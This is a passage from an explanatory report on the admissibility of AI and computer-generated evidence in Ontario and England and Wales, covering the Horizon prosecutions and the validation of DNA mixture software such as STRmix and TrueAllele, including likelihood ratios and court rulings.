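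The 2025 draft had a shorter list, but a proponent had to comply with it automatically. The Law Commission of Ontario's *Consultation on proposals for Rules of Civil Procedure relating to evidence* (2025) reproduces the wording, which says a party "shall" identify the software and the categories of training data, and provide evidence that the output is valid and reliable. If the final text keeps "may", the proponent's burden will depend on what the judge asks for. That suits a small claim in which nobody disputes the output, but it could hurt an unrepresented litigant who doesn't know what to request.

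Prompts are the most delicate item on the list. Lauwers gives the example of asking an AI system to compare someone's productivity, or their lack of productivity, with that of their colleagues. The two prompts would produce materially different answers. An employer defending a dismissal could use the second and show the court the answer without the prompt.

But a prompt can also reveal a party's litigation strategy, and solicitor-client privilege arguably protects it. The draft therefore gives the opponent no automatic right to see prompts and leaves disclosure to the judge. Lauwers told Wilbur that courts won't force parties to disclose their prompts, "but if you don't, we may not admit the evidence".

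This is a sensible compromise, since privilege exists to protect confidential advice and a party does not need to turn that advice into evidence. But an employer might try twenty prompts and keep the answer it likes best. Disclosing only the prompt that produced it would not reveal the other nineteen, so a judge would have to ask for the whole series.

The Law Commission of Ontario, the province's law reform agency, supported the 2025 proposals but thought that "valid and reliable" needed more definition. Neither word has an agreed standard when it describes AI. "Valid" could mean only that a system operates as its designers intended, even if its results are discriminatory or incomplete. Laboratory test results can also differ dramatically from those in the real world. The commission wanted proponents to show that the underlying data represented the people the system was assessing, and that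 somebody had audited the system for bias.

The commission was also worried about cost, because an opponent who wants to contest a claim of validity needs technically skilled lawyers and probably an expert. It proposed telling judges to consider access to justice whenever they apply the rules. That would give a judge a reason to allow more time or order more disclosure, but it would not pay for the expert.

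A separate proposal in the 2025 draft applied to AI output that would count as expert evidence if a person gave it. Its structure resembled that of the proposed federal Rule 707, but it also covered output offered with an expert. The judge had to find that the output was relevant and necessary and that no other rule excluded it. These conditions come from *R. v. Mohan* (1994), in which the Supreme Court of Canada set the test for expert evidence. *Mohan* also requires a properly qualified expert, which makes little sense for a program. Instead, the draft required valid and reliable data, methods and application to the facts. The judge could still exclude output that met every requirement if its probative value did not exceed its prejudicial effect.

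The draft used the same balancing test for suspected fabrications, where it worked less well. If a recording could reasonably be fake and a jury could reasonably believe it, the proponent had to show on the balance of probabilities that its probative value exceeded its prejudicial effect. The Law Commission of Ontario objected that the dispute over a suspected deepfake is about whether the recording is real, but the test is about whether evidence will lead people to reason well or badly.

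Lauwers's summary describes a different approach, in which a court presumes material inadmissible once it finds that the material is undisclosed AI-generated content. The draft federal Rule 901(c), quoted in Quinn Emanuel's *Adapting the Rules of Evidence for the Age of AI* (2025), specifies what each side must show. In Ontario, much will depend on who must persuade the judge that AI made the item.

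All of this concerns civil cases. The commission is studying equivalent rules for criminal cases separately and expects the civil rules to become a foundation for them.

### The English presumption that computers work

For much of the 1980s and 1990s, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 made a statement in a computer-produced document inadmissible in England and Wales unless the party relying on it showed two things. The first was that there were no reasonable grounds for believing the statement was inaccurate because of improper use of the computer. The second was that the computer had been "operating properly" at all material times, or that any fault had not affected the document. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sets out the section's text.

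The Law Commission, the official law reform body for England and Wales, consulted on the section in 1995. The Post Office, which brought private prosecutions, replied that the requirement was "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint", according to Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office’s prosecution rampage*. It wanted courts to presume that a machine was in working order and leave the defence to argue otherwise. In 1997 the commission recommended repealing the section without replacement. The Law Gazette quotes its conclusion that the section "serves no useful purpose".

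Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, and from 2000 the common law applied in its place. Courts now assume that a mechanical instrument was working properly when it produced the evidence, unless someone shows a reason to doubt it. The Law Commission counted computers as mechanical instruments for this purpose, according to *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), a page from the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies. The presumption also applies in civil cases, according to *Computer-Generated Evidence*, a note from the law firm Bird & Bird.

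The defence can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may not have been working correctly. The party relying on the output must then prove that it was. Mason, in *The presumption that computers are reliable*, writes that the threshold for rebuttal is low in principle, and that in a criminal trial the prosecution must then prove reliability to the criminal standard. In theory, this is stricter than the US federal rule, under which a prosecutor only has to show that reliability is more likely than not, but it applies only if the defence can first rebut the presumption.

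The idea of a working computer is also ambiguous. A program can run exactly as its developers wrote it and still give wrong answers because they wrote it badly. A machine learning system can give wrong answers even when its code has no mistakes. A face recognition system that wrongly reports a match in 1% of comparisons is operating normally each time it does so. The presumption suits a clock or a speedometer, which is normally right unless it breaks, but it is little help in judging whether a statistical method is sound.

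### What the Horizon prosecutions showed

Horizon was a Fujitsu accounting system that the Post Office introduced in its branches from 1999. When Horizon showed shortfalls, the Post Office held the subpostmasters who ran the branches responsible and prosecuted many of them. In December 2019, a High Court case brought by subpostmasters established that computer errors had caused such shortfalls.

According to Computer Weekly, an average of six subpostmasters or staff a year were convicted between 1991 and the year before Horizon arrived. It puts the later increase at 766%, which would mean about 52 a year, and a headline on the same site gives a total of more than 900 convictions. These figures show the scale of the injustice but not how much of it the presumption caused, because the legal change and the faulty software arrived at almost the same time, and Horizon would have produced false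 shortfalls under any rule of evidence.

Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says that, to its author's knowledge, nobody ever quoted the presumption in a case involving a subpostmaster. The presumption may still have had an effect, because a prosecutor who doesn't have to prove that a system works has no reason to mention the rule, and a defendant who can't explain a shortfall may plead guilty before anyone examines the software. But when the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it relied on the Post Office's failures to investigate Horizon's problems and disclose them to the defence. The low threshold for rebutting the presumption was of little use to subpostmasters because the Post Office held the evidence they needed.

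Section 69 would probably have protected the subpostmasters less than its supporters hope. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's computerized tills were working, and held that the section did not normally require a computer expert. A Post Office employee might have given similar evidence about Horizon in good faith.

Before Horizon, when section 69 was still in force, Post Office branches used Capture, a program they installed from floppy disks. Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords in March 2026 that Capture was faulty and that there were probably fewer than 30 Capture convictions to review. The first was going to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing the appeal. If he is right about the program, a formal duty to prove that the computer worked did not prevent those convictions.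 Defendants also needed error records and someone who could interpret them.

### Attempts at reform since 2025

The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption between January 21 and April 15, 2025. It proposed limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of fraud detection programs. The proposal would exclude material that a device merely captures or records, such as text messages, photographs, breathalyser readouts and phone extraction reports.

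Breathalysers are an odd inclusion on that list, because a breath tester calculates its result and the result can be wrong. The ministry may have been thinking of caseloads. It noted that prosecutors use computer evidence in large numbers of driving cases, and a duty to prove every device reliable could slow them all.

PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on probabilistic AI in criminal justice, told the ministry that both section 69 and the presumption were out of date because they came from a period when the main concern was computerized records. Police now use systems whose outputs are uncertain by design. It recommended putting the burden of proof on the prosecution and using three tiers of scrutiny, which would at least let courts treat a face match differently from a till receipt.

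Members of the House of Lords then tried to change the law through the Victims and Courts Bill. In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti moved an amendment to bring back section 69, then withdrew it (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). In March she proposed a more flexible version. It would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody reasonably could, or if the court was "reasonably satisfied" of its reliability.

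The March version partly met the government's main objection. A minister had said in 2024 that "Almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent", so changing the burden of proof could impede prosecutors. Under the amendment, routine evidence would have needed no proof. Its weakness was the second condition, because a defendant who has never seen how a system works may struggle to persuade a judge that a challenge is reasonable. In the same debate, Baroness Kidron asked the minister, Baroness Levitt, how someone harmed by a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system, according to Parallel Parliament.

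Levitt had also sent a letter about other countries to Lord Arbuthnot, another of the campaigners. In his summary, France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory procedure for authentication. He argued that criminal justice still functioned in these countries. That fairly answers the claim that any stricter rule is unworkable, though the Indian example concerns only authentication.

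Chakrabarti withdrew the second amendment as well. According to Parallel Parliament, Arbuthnot told the Lords that he had left a meeting with Levitt believing she would act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead of legislation. On May 1, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, approved amendments for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken. The committee's minutes, *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026), describe the amendments as promoting compliance with two existing provisions on hearsay and on computer output that depends on information people supply. The committee also discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly.

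These amendments seem much narrower than abolishing the presumption. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's next set of changes, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, mostly came into force on October 5, 2026 and did not change the part on hearsay. In June the committee agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible in criminal cases, which remains a question for the common law.

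### The Forensic Science Regulator's code

The most detailed English requirements for forensic laboratories are in the Forensic Science Regulator's statutory code, which has been in force since October 2023 and covers specified forensic activities in England and Wales. A laboratory must validate a method before using it in casework. It must first define the needs of those who will use the results, including the courts, and assess what could go wrong. It then sets the criteria for success, tests the method against them, and writes a report on the results and the method's limits. A laboratory that adopts a method validated elsewhere must still check that the method works when its own staff use it.

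In the pistol case, this would give the defence specific documents to request. The code sets no maximum error rate, and a breach does not automatically make evidence inadmissible, although a court may take it into account. If prosecutors call the analyst as an expert, the common law also requires the analyst's opinion to have a sufficiently reliable scientific basis, which the presumption about computers would not supply.

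### The European Union's AI Act

The EU regulates some of these tools as products and leaves admissibility to national law. Its AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended for police or prosecutors to use in evaluating the reliability of evidence during a criminal investigation or prosecution. Providers of such systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation and state how accurate the system is. Those documents could help a court, but the high-risk category does not clearly include programs that produce evidence, such as the DNA software. As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so the dates may have changed.

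### Who must prove what

| Place | Who must do what | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| US federal courts, expert testimony | The proponent proves the four requirements of Rule 702 | More likely than not |
| Louisiana, civil cases | The attorney checks that evidence is authentic | Reasonable diligence, which is a duty of care |
| California, computer printouts | The opponent offers evidence of inaccuracy, and the proponent then proves that the printout matches the stored information | Preponderance of the evidence for the proponent |
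| Ontario, 2025 civil draft | The proponent shows that AI output is valid and reliable | None stated for this requirement; civil courts normally use the balance of probabilities |
| England and Wales, criminal cases | The defence shows that the computer may have been faulty, and the prosecution then proves that it was working | Low threshold for the defence, then the criminal standard for the prosecution |

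## DNA mixture software: how it works and how it is tested

Whichever side has the burden of proof, a dispute over software output eventually depends on whether the software is accurate. There is probably more evidence about the accuracy of DNA mixture programs than about that of any other software whose conclusions reach juries. One reason is that they are unusually easy to test, since laboratories can make mixtures from known donors. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) wrote in 2016 that preparing and processing hundreds of such mixtures takes a few weeks or less.

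The FBI's quality standards also require laboratories to test their methods before using them on cases. *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), a review of the evidence written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists 72 published studies of the software and 20 summaries of tests that laboratories ran themselves.

Forensic scientists call the technique probabilistic genotyping. In 2016 the two most widely used programs were STRmix, which scientists at New Zealand's Institute of Environmental Science and Research helped develop, and TrueAllele, from the company Cybergenetics. New York City's medical examiner's office had its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool, and later contributed data to a large test of STRmix.

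### From a swab to a row of peaks

A forensic DNA test examines about 20 to 24 places in the genome, called markers, where a short sequence repeats. The number of repeats varies from person to person. Everyone has two versions of each marker, called alleles, one from each parent. Someone who inherited 12 repeats from one parent and 16 from the other has the genotype 12,16 at that marker.

The laboratory extracts the DNA from the swab, makes millions of fluorescently dyed copies of each marker, and sorts the copies by length. The result is a chart of peaks. A peak's position gives the number of repeats, and its height shows roughly how much of that allele the machine detected. A single person normally produces one or two peaks at each marker, so three or more peaks at several markers indicate a mixture.

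Suppose that at one marker the pistol swab shows tall peaks at 12 and 16 and short peaks at 15 and 18. More than one pair of genotypes could produce this pattern. The most obvious pair is a person with 12,16 who left most of the DNA and a second person with 15,18 who left the rest. But the copying process sometimes makes fragments that are one repeat too short, an error called stutter, so the short peak at 15 could be a by-product of the tall one at 16. In that case the second person might be 18,18, or 16,18 with the 16 hidden under the first person's peak.

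Small samples make mixtures harder to interpret. A swab from a handled object may contain only tens of cells, and chance then determines which alleles are copied well. An allele in the sample can fail to appear in the results (drop-out), and a stray one can appear (drop-in). A laboratory that tests the same small sample twice may get different peaks. The number of contributors may also be unclear, because people share common alleles and relatives share more of them.

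Before this software, analysts decided largely by judgment which peaks to count. They then often calculated the share of the population they could not exclude as contributors, a method that cannot handle drop-out. PCAST describes an experiment in which Dror and Hampikian gave 17 analysts the DNA data from a real gang rape case. The two original analysts had said they could not exclude one suspect, and they knew that another suspect had implicated him. Only one of the 17 agreed with them, and 12 excluded him. When Texas laboratories recalculated old results under revised methods in 2015, one statistic changed from 1 in 1.4 billion to 1 in 36. PCAST concluded that the older approach was not scientifically valid and that laboratories should move quickly to software.

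### How the program scores the possibilities

Discrete programs, the simpler kind, analyze only which alleles appear, and allow for drop-out and drop-in. Continuous programs, including STRmix and TrueAllele, also use peak heights.

With most programs, the analyst first enters the peak data and the number of contributors. A continuous program then proposes a genotype for each contributor, along with values such as how much DNA each person left and how degraded it is. It calculates what peaks that combination should produce and scores the proposal by how closely those peaks match the real ones. It repeats this many thousands of times, changing the proposal slightly each time and returning most often to combinations that fit well. This search, called Markov chain Monte Carlo, gives each genotype combination a weight that reflects how well it explains the peaks. The search involves random steps,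 so two runs on the same data give slightly different answers.

The weights at the pistol marker might look like this if the first person is clearly 12,16. The figures are invented, and a real program would consider many more combinations.

| Second person's possible genotype | Weight | Share of the population with it | Weight × share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,18 | 1.0 | 2% | 0.020 |
| 18,18 | 0.5 | 1% | 0.005 |
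| 16,18 | 0.5 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Total | | | 0.045 |

Suppose the defendant is 15,18. If he is the second contributor, the peaks get a score of 1.0. If the second contributor is an unknown person, the expected score is the total in the last column, 0.045. Dividing 1.0 by 0.045 gives about 22, so the peaks are about 22 times more probable if the defendant contributed than if an unknown person did. Ambiguity in the data lowers this figure, as it should. If the peaks had left no doubt that the second contributor was 15,18, the figure would have been 1.0 divided by 0.02, or 50.

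The program does this at every marker and multiplies the results. A result of 22 at each of twenty markers would give a 27-digit number, which is why reports contain such large figures. If an error slightly inflates the result at each marker, the inflation also multiplies.

The answer also depends on the two hypotheses the analyst compares. Usually one is that the defendant and some unknown people contributed DNA, and the other is that only unknown people unrelated to him did. Butler and colleagues reproduce a textbook example with only two markers. The basic calculation gave 2,895. A correction for shared ancestry in the population reduced it to 1,144, and assuming that the victim's DNA was in the sample raised it to 4,143. When the alternative contributor was the suspect's brother instead of a stranger, it fell to 8. If the defendant's brother also had access to the pistol, the defense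 lawyer should ask for that last calculation.

### What the likelihood ratio means

The number in the report is a likelihood ratio. If E is the DNA evidence, H1 the hypothesis that the defendant contributed to the mixture and H2 the hypothesis that he did not, then

likelihood ratio = Pr(E | H1) ÷ Pr(E | H2)

where Pr(E | H1) means the probability of the evidence if H1 is true. A ratio above 1 supports H1, a ratio below 1 supports H2, and a ratio of 1 supports neither.

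The ratio shows how much the evidence should change someone's opinion, so its effect depends on what that opinion was before. Bayes' theorem gives the rule:

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

Suppose the program reports a ratio of 10,000 for the pistol, and the odds that the defendant's DNA is on the grip, based only on the other evidence, are 1 to 1,000,000. The odds might be that low if police found him by searching a large database and nothing else connects him to the crime. Multiplying them by the ratio raises them to 1 to 100, so the probability that he contributed DNA is still only about 1%.

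A prosecutor who told the jury that the odds were 10,000 to 1 that the DNA was the defendant's would be claiming a probability of 99.99%. This mistake, known as the prosecutor's fallacy, confuses the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true with the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. For example, almost every cow has four legs, but an animal with four legs is probably not a cow. If stronger evidence against the defendant had already put the odds at 1 to 10, the same likelihood ratio of 10,000 would raise them to 1,000 to 1.

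The verbal scale that the Justice Department adopted in 2018 can still confuse jurors. It describes ratios from 100 up to 10,000 as "moderate support", from 10,000 up to a million as "strong support", and above a million as "very strong support". The result in the first example therefore counts as "strong support", although the defendant probably did not contribute to the mixture. The label accurately describes the evidence, but jurors could easily take it to mean that the defendant probably did contribute.

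Even if the DNA were certainly the defendant's, that would not prove him guilty. The ratio concerns whose DNA is in the sample, not how or when it got there. He might have handled the pistol a week before the crime, or shaken hands with someone who then picked it up.

Statisticians also disagree about whether an expert should give jurors a likelihood ratio. Lund and Iyer argue that the framework was designed for a person making their own decision, and that someone else cannot automatically adopt that person's ratio. Others reply that the expert is only advising, and that jurors can accept, reject or adapt the figure. In principle they can, but they have no obvious way to adapt a number that depends on a statistical model they have never seen.

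### Testing a number that has no true value

Roth's second objection to validation studies was that a program that rarely falsely implicates anyone could still produce likelihood ratios that are too high. Testers know who contributed to a test mixture, but not whether the correct ratio for a contributor is ten thousand or ten million. Butler and colleagues go further and argue that no single true ratio exists, because the result depends on the model, the assumptions and the hypotheses.

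Testers look at patterns across many comparisons. First, they run the program on mixtures whose contributors are known and compare each mixture with those contributors. The likelihood ratios should be well above 1 when a person left plenty of DNA, and should fall towards 1 as the amount shrinks or the number of contributors grows. Next, they compare the same mixtures with people who did not contribute. Those ratios should be far below 1 and should rise towards 1 as the data get worse. A program that follows both trends reports weaker evidence when it has less information.

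Testers use calibration to check whether the ratios are the right size, which the trends do not show. *Internal validation of STRmix™* (Bright, Richards and colleagues, 2018) sets out two rules for comparisons with unrelated non-contributors. Their ratios should average about 1, and the chance of a ratio of x or more should be no higher than 1 in x. For example, no more than one non-contributor in 10,000 should get a ratio of 10,000 or higher.

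Both rules follow from the definition of the ratio. Averaging the ratio over non-contributors means multiplying each possible value, Pr(E | H1) ÷ Pr(E | H2), by how often that evidence occurs when H2 is true, which is Pr(E | H2), and adding the products. The Pr(E | H2) terms cancel, leaving the sum of Pr(E | H1) over every possible result, which is 1. The second rule follows from the first, because if more than one non-contributor in 10,000 scored 10,000 or higher, those scores alone would push the average above 1.

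The second rule also explains the worked example. Among a million people who never touched the pistol, up to 100 could be expected to score 10,000 or more. With one true contributor and about 100 false ones, the odds that any one of these high scorers is the true contributor are about 1 to 100.

Calibration partly answers Roth's objection, because a program that routinely inflated its ratios would break the rule. But a program that reported 1 for everyone would satisfy both rules and be useless, so testers also need to measure how well it separates contributors from non-contributors. The rule for non-contributors covers only unrelated people, so a contributor's brother would get high ratios far more often. Calibration also describes a group of results, so it cannot show that the ratio in a particular case is right.

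The most serious limit is that very large ratios are hard to test. Directly checking a ratio of a billion takes more than a billion comparisons with non-contributors, unless testers use statistical shortcuts that concentrate on the rare high scores. Ordinary tests can therefore show that a program's ratios of 1,000 are about right, but they provide much less evidence about its ratios of a trillion, for which a court is relying on the model.

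### The developer's tests and the laboratory's own

In developmental validation, a program's developer tests whether the statistical model and the code work in general. Each laboratory must then carry out an internal validation with its own chemical kits, instruments, settings and staff. The 2020 edition of the FBI standards requires the developer's work to include a peer-reviewed publication on the underlying science. The laboratory's study must include mixtures that cover the range of contributor numbers, DNA amounts and proportions the laboratory expects in casework. The Scientific Working Group on DNA Analysis Methods, a body of forensic DNA specialists, publishes more detailed guidelines.

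The second stage matters because the same program can give very different results when another part of the laboratory process changes. Butler and colleagues discuss a 2022 experiment that compared a rapid DNA instrument with a standard laboratory process. The software was the same, but on 9 of 30 samples the ratios appeared to differ by a factor of at least ten billion. The rapid instrument generally produced lower peaks, and their heights varied differently. Nobody was proposing to use the rapid instrument for mixtures in casework, but a developer's study on one type of equipment clearly can't replace tests on another.

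Analysts' choices also affect the results. In one proficiency test, participants received a four-person mixture with some drop-out. They estimated between three and five contributors, and their likelihood ratios ranged from about 100 to about 10^28. Seven wrongly excluded a true contributor. Participants used several programs and different hypotheses, so the software was not the only cause of the spread, which a jury hearing from just one of them would not see.

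The FBI standards set no maximum error rate. The laboratory's technical leader decides whether the results are good enough and may limit the method, for example to mixtures of DNA from up to four people or samples with at least 100 picograms (trillionths of a gram). An outside auditor must review each validation study once. Laboratories do not have to publish their validation data, and few do. Butler's team could not find public information clearly linking any laboratory's rules for casework to its test results. In the pistol case, the defence would need to ask for the internal validation data as well as the published studies of the program.

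### The President's Council sets a limit

In 2016, PCAST examined the published evidence and assessed each forensic method for two kinds of validity. A method had foundational validity if studies had shown that it works for a given range of samples, and validity as applied if the analyst had used it properly and within that range. A program could therefore be valid for some mixtures and unproven for others.

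The council considered the programs a major improvement on human judgment. But it found foundational validity only for some programs, and only for mixtures of up to three people in which each person contributed at least 20% of the intact DNA. The total amount of DNA also had to exceed the method's minimum. For more complicated samples, the council found little published evidence. Two studies of TrueAllele had tested 7 and 17 distinct four-person mixtures, with relatively large amounts of DNA. Two studies of STRmix had tested 2 and 3, with much smaller amounts. The council noted that validating an important diagnostic test in human genetics would typically involve hundreds of distinct samples.

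The council was also concerned that developers had carried out most of the studies, and it knew of no independent group that had compared the programs. It wanted researchers with no stake in the outcome to test how performance changed with the number of contributors, the alleles they shared and the amount of DNA each left. It expected the range of mixtures for which the programs had been shown to be valid to grow as more studies appeared.

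The developers objected to the limits. STRmix's team questioned the scientific basis for the 20% figure, given the existing literature. Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele, had given the council 34 validation studies, seven of them peer-reviewed. According to the company's *TrueAllele solves 1963 Winnebago cold case using “inconclusive” DNA*, a 2015 study had shown that the program was reliable for mixtures of up to five people, including contributors who supplied only 1% of the DNA.

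This disagreement was partly about what counts as evidence. The council relied on published work, while the developers and laboratories also had unpublished tests. The council's approach suits a court better, since a defendant cannot examine an unpublished study. The 20% line is harder to defend as a scientific boundary, because performance declines gradually as a contributor's share falls, with no abrupt change at 20%. The figure is best understood as the limit of what published tests had covered by 2016.

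The council also changed how it described the limit. In 2016 it applied the 20% minimum to the smallest contributor, but its 2017 addendum, as quoted by Bright and colleagues, referred to three-person mixtures in which "the person of interest" makes up at least 20% of the sample (PCAST, 2017). Suppose three people contributed 60%, 30% and 10% of the DNA on the pistol, and the defendant's profile fits the 30% share. The mixture fails the 2016 version because the smallest share is 10%, but it passes the 2017 version because the share that fits the defendant's profile is above 20%.

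### The developers' multi-laboratory reply

Bright and colleagues responded to the council with a much larger dataset. Thirty-one laboratories sent in 2,825 mixtures of three to six people from their internal validations of STRmix. Each laboratory estimated the number of contributors as it would in a real case. Staff at the New Zealand institute then used the program to compare every mixture with its true contributors and with 10,000 simulated non-contributors.

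Many of these samples were beyond the council's limit. At least one person supplied less than 20% of the DNA in 69.5% of the mixtures that the laboratories judged to have three contributors, 96.5% of those with four, and all of those with five.

The team counted about 20 million comparisons with non-contributors, although 10,000 for each mixture would make 28 million. The average ratio was 0.12, which is below 1 because the simulation did not produce the very rare profiles that would have scored highest. Twenty non-contributors scored above 10,000, and the highest reached 505,924. The calibration rule allows up to 2,000 scores that high in 20 million comparisons, so the program did far better than required. All twenty high scorers happened to share many alleles with the mixture, between 61% and 98%.

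The program wrongly excluded some true contributors, often because the laboratory had underestimated the number of people. In one example, five people had contributed but the laboratory assumed four. One marker had eight tall peaks, exactly enough for four people with two different alleles each, so the program gave a ratio of zero to a real contributor who had two copies of the same allele. The assumption that three people's DNA is on the pistol could matter just as much.

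This is strong evidence that STRmix seldom produces a high ratio for an unrelated person, even with mixtures more complex than those the council had accepted. The evidence is weaker for the largest mixtures because laboratories often mixed DNA from the same few people in different proportions. The 1,136 mixtures judged to have four contributors came from 132 combinations of people, and the 98 judged to have five came from 14. The team also used the same population's allele frequencies to simulate the non-contributors and to calculate the ratios, so the test could not show what happens when a suspect's ancestry differs from the population the analyst assumed.

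The study only partly satisfied the council's request for independence. The developers did not choose the mixtures, and they report that they left out no data. But they ran the analysis, and 28 of the 31 laboratories were already using STRmix in casework, so most participants had a stake in a good result. The developers also deferred the council's question about disagreements between programs.

### The NIST review

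Butler and colleagues published a draft of their review in June 2021 and the final version in December 2024. They set out to assess the reliability of DNA mixture interpretation using public data. They concluded that nobody could say in general how reliable the ratios these programs report are, largely because there is no true ratio to compare them with.

They call probabilistic genotyping the best available tool for interpreting mixtures, but say its reliability varies with the sample. A laboratory's excellent results with two-person mixtures are weak evidence of how well it will interpret a four-person mixture in which the suspect left only a trace of DNA. They write that an expert needs validation data from known samples about as complex as the one in the case. Good results on harder samples can also give confidence about an easier one.

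There was too little public data for an outsider to make that assessment. Published studies often left out the individual ratios or the contributors' genotypes, so readers could not work out why the program had performed poorly on a given mixture. The team lists 14 items that a laboratory should report for each test, including the number of contributors, the amount of DNA, the settings and the resulting ratio.

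Several laboratories replied that auditors had already reviewed their data, and invited the NIST team to inspect it privately. The team declined, arguing that a private inspection would only replace trust in the laboratory with trust in NIST. That was reasonable for a review of public evidence, but it left the quality of the unpublished tests unknown. The laboratories' methods may therefore be reliable, even though the review found that outsiders can't verify this.

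PCAST's approach is easier for a judge to use, because the judge only has to check whether a mixture falls within the stated range. NIST's is more scientifically accurate, but it requires the proponent to produce test data that resemble the case, and someone has to decide how close the resemblance must be.

### Different programs, same sample

Comparing the results of different programs on the same mixture is another way to test a likelihood ratio, which has no true value to check it against. Agreement doesn't prove that either program is right, since both could share a mistaken assumption, but a large disagreement shows that at least one of them models the data badly. Butler and colleagues summarize 20 such comparisons.

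A program usually gives similar results when it is run again on the same data. Riman and colleagues (2024) had three laboratories run STRmix on 265 profiles with identical input files and settings, and more than 92% of the likelihood ratios were within a factor of ten of each other. Differences between programs are larger. Cheng and colleagues (2021) compared STRmix with EuroForMix, another continuous program, and found that 84% of the ratios for true contributors without rare alleles were within a factor of 100 of each other. They also found a coding error in EuroForMix.

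Greenspoon and colleagues (2024) compared STRmix with TrueAllele on 48 mixtures of two to four people, which allowed 152 comparisons:

| Difference between the two ratios | Comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a factor of 100 | 79 | 52% |
| Between 100 and 10,000 | 33 | 22% |
| 10,000 or more | 40 | 26% |

Greenspoon's team nevertheless concluded that the programs agreed more than 90% of the time, because only 14 of the differences would have changed the conclusion about a person. Some large differences are harmless. In another comparison, one program reported about 7 × 10^16 and another about 6 × 10^28 for the same mixture, and both figures are overwhelming evidence. But the team also treated ratios between 1/1,000 and 1,000 as inconclusive. If one program reported 2 and the other 900, the team would see no meaningful disagreement. An analyst using the Justice Department's scale would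 report "limited support" for the first and "moderate support" for the second. The 90% figure therefore applies only to laboratories that also treat such results as inconclusive.

The worst case involved a contributor who had left a small amount of degraded DNA in a four-person mixture. STRmix gave a ratio in the millions in favour of inclusion, and TrueAllele gave one in the millions against. The NIST review puts the gap at 14 orders of magnitude in one place and 15 in another. The programs differ in how they treat missing alleles and stutter, and TrueAllele also models very low peaks that a laboratory using STRmix may discard as noise.

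Most of the serious disagreements involve people who left very little DNA. Kalafut (2022) presented a project on the consistency of STRmix that covered eight laboratories, 115 mixtures and more than 61 million ratios. An eight-laboratory study published in 2024, which the NIST review quotes, found that results became essentially identical once a contributor had left roughly 100 to 150 picograms. Butler and colleagues point out that the study does not address whether laboratories should restrict the software to samples with at least that much DNA. Such a rule would remove much of the uncertainty, but it would also exclude many swabs from objects that people have only touched, such as the pistol grip. Laboratories adopted the software largely to interpret samples like these.

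## Whether the tests cover the case at hand: rulings on DNA software

A proponent who has shown that a DNA program works in general must also show that it was tested on samples like the one in the case, because Rule 702 requires the expert's opinion to reflect a reliable application of the method to the facts. A judge can compare the validation studies with the sample on five points: the number of contributors, the amount of DNA, the share of it that fits the suspect's profile, the version of the software, and the laboratory that produced the data.

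Most judges who have ruled on these programs have admitted the results. Those who excluded them usually accepted the program itself and objected to its use by a particular laboratory or on a particular sample.

### A laboratory that had not validated the program

In October 2011 someone strangled a 12-year-old boy, Garrett Phillips, in an apartment in Potsdam, New York. Police suspected Nick Hillary, who had dated the boy's mother. The state police laboratory excluded him from every DNA sample it could compare except scrapings from the boy's fingernails, which held too little genetic information to include or exclude him. TrueAllele gave an inconclusive result. After Hillary was indicted in 2014, the prosecution had the laboratory send its data to the New Zealand institute behind STRmix. John Buckleton, one of the program's developers, prepared the analysis.

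In *People v. Hillary* (2016), Judge Felix Catena ruled in two stages, as New York law requires. He first found, under *Frye*, that scientists generally accept STRmix. He then considered whether the experts had used it properly in this case, and excluded the result because the state police laboratory had never carried out an internal validation of the program.

Because the laboratory had not validated STRmix, Buckleton had to assemble the program's six laboratory-dependent settings from whatever sources he thought reliable. He used stutter data from the laboratory, though by his own account the data "did not serve the purpose". He set the rate of drop-in (stray alleles) to zero because the laboratory had never measured one, and a higher rate would have helped Hillary. Buckleton told the court that validation in the laboratory was best practice and that he had done the next best thing. He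 trusted the program to tolerate small inaccuracies in the settings.

Prosecutors argued that the New York laboratory did not need to validate STRmix because the New Zealand institute had run the program and validated it. But the institute had validated it on its own data. Catena thought the argument understated how much the result depends on the laboratory that generates the peaks. The experiment comparing a rapid DNA instrument with a standard laboratory process supports his view.

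In September 2016 Catena refused to reconsider, because nobody disputed that the validation was missing. He acquitted Hillary later that month, according to Cybergenetics' *Hillary acquitted of Potsdam murder by New York judge* (2016).

### A 7% share of the DNA

Police in Michigan found a pistol in a chest that belonged to Daniel Gissantaner's roommate, and prosecutors charged Gissantaner, who had a felony conviction, with possessing it. The state police laboratory judged the DNA on the gun to be a mixture from three people, and STRmix estimated that they had supplied 68%, 25% and 7% of it. Gissantaner's profile fitted the 7% share, about 49 picograms of DNA, the amount in eight or nine cells, with a likelihood ratio of 49 million. That share is below the 20% minimum the President's Council had proposed.

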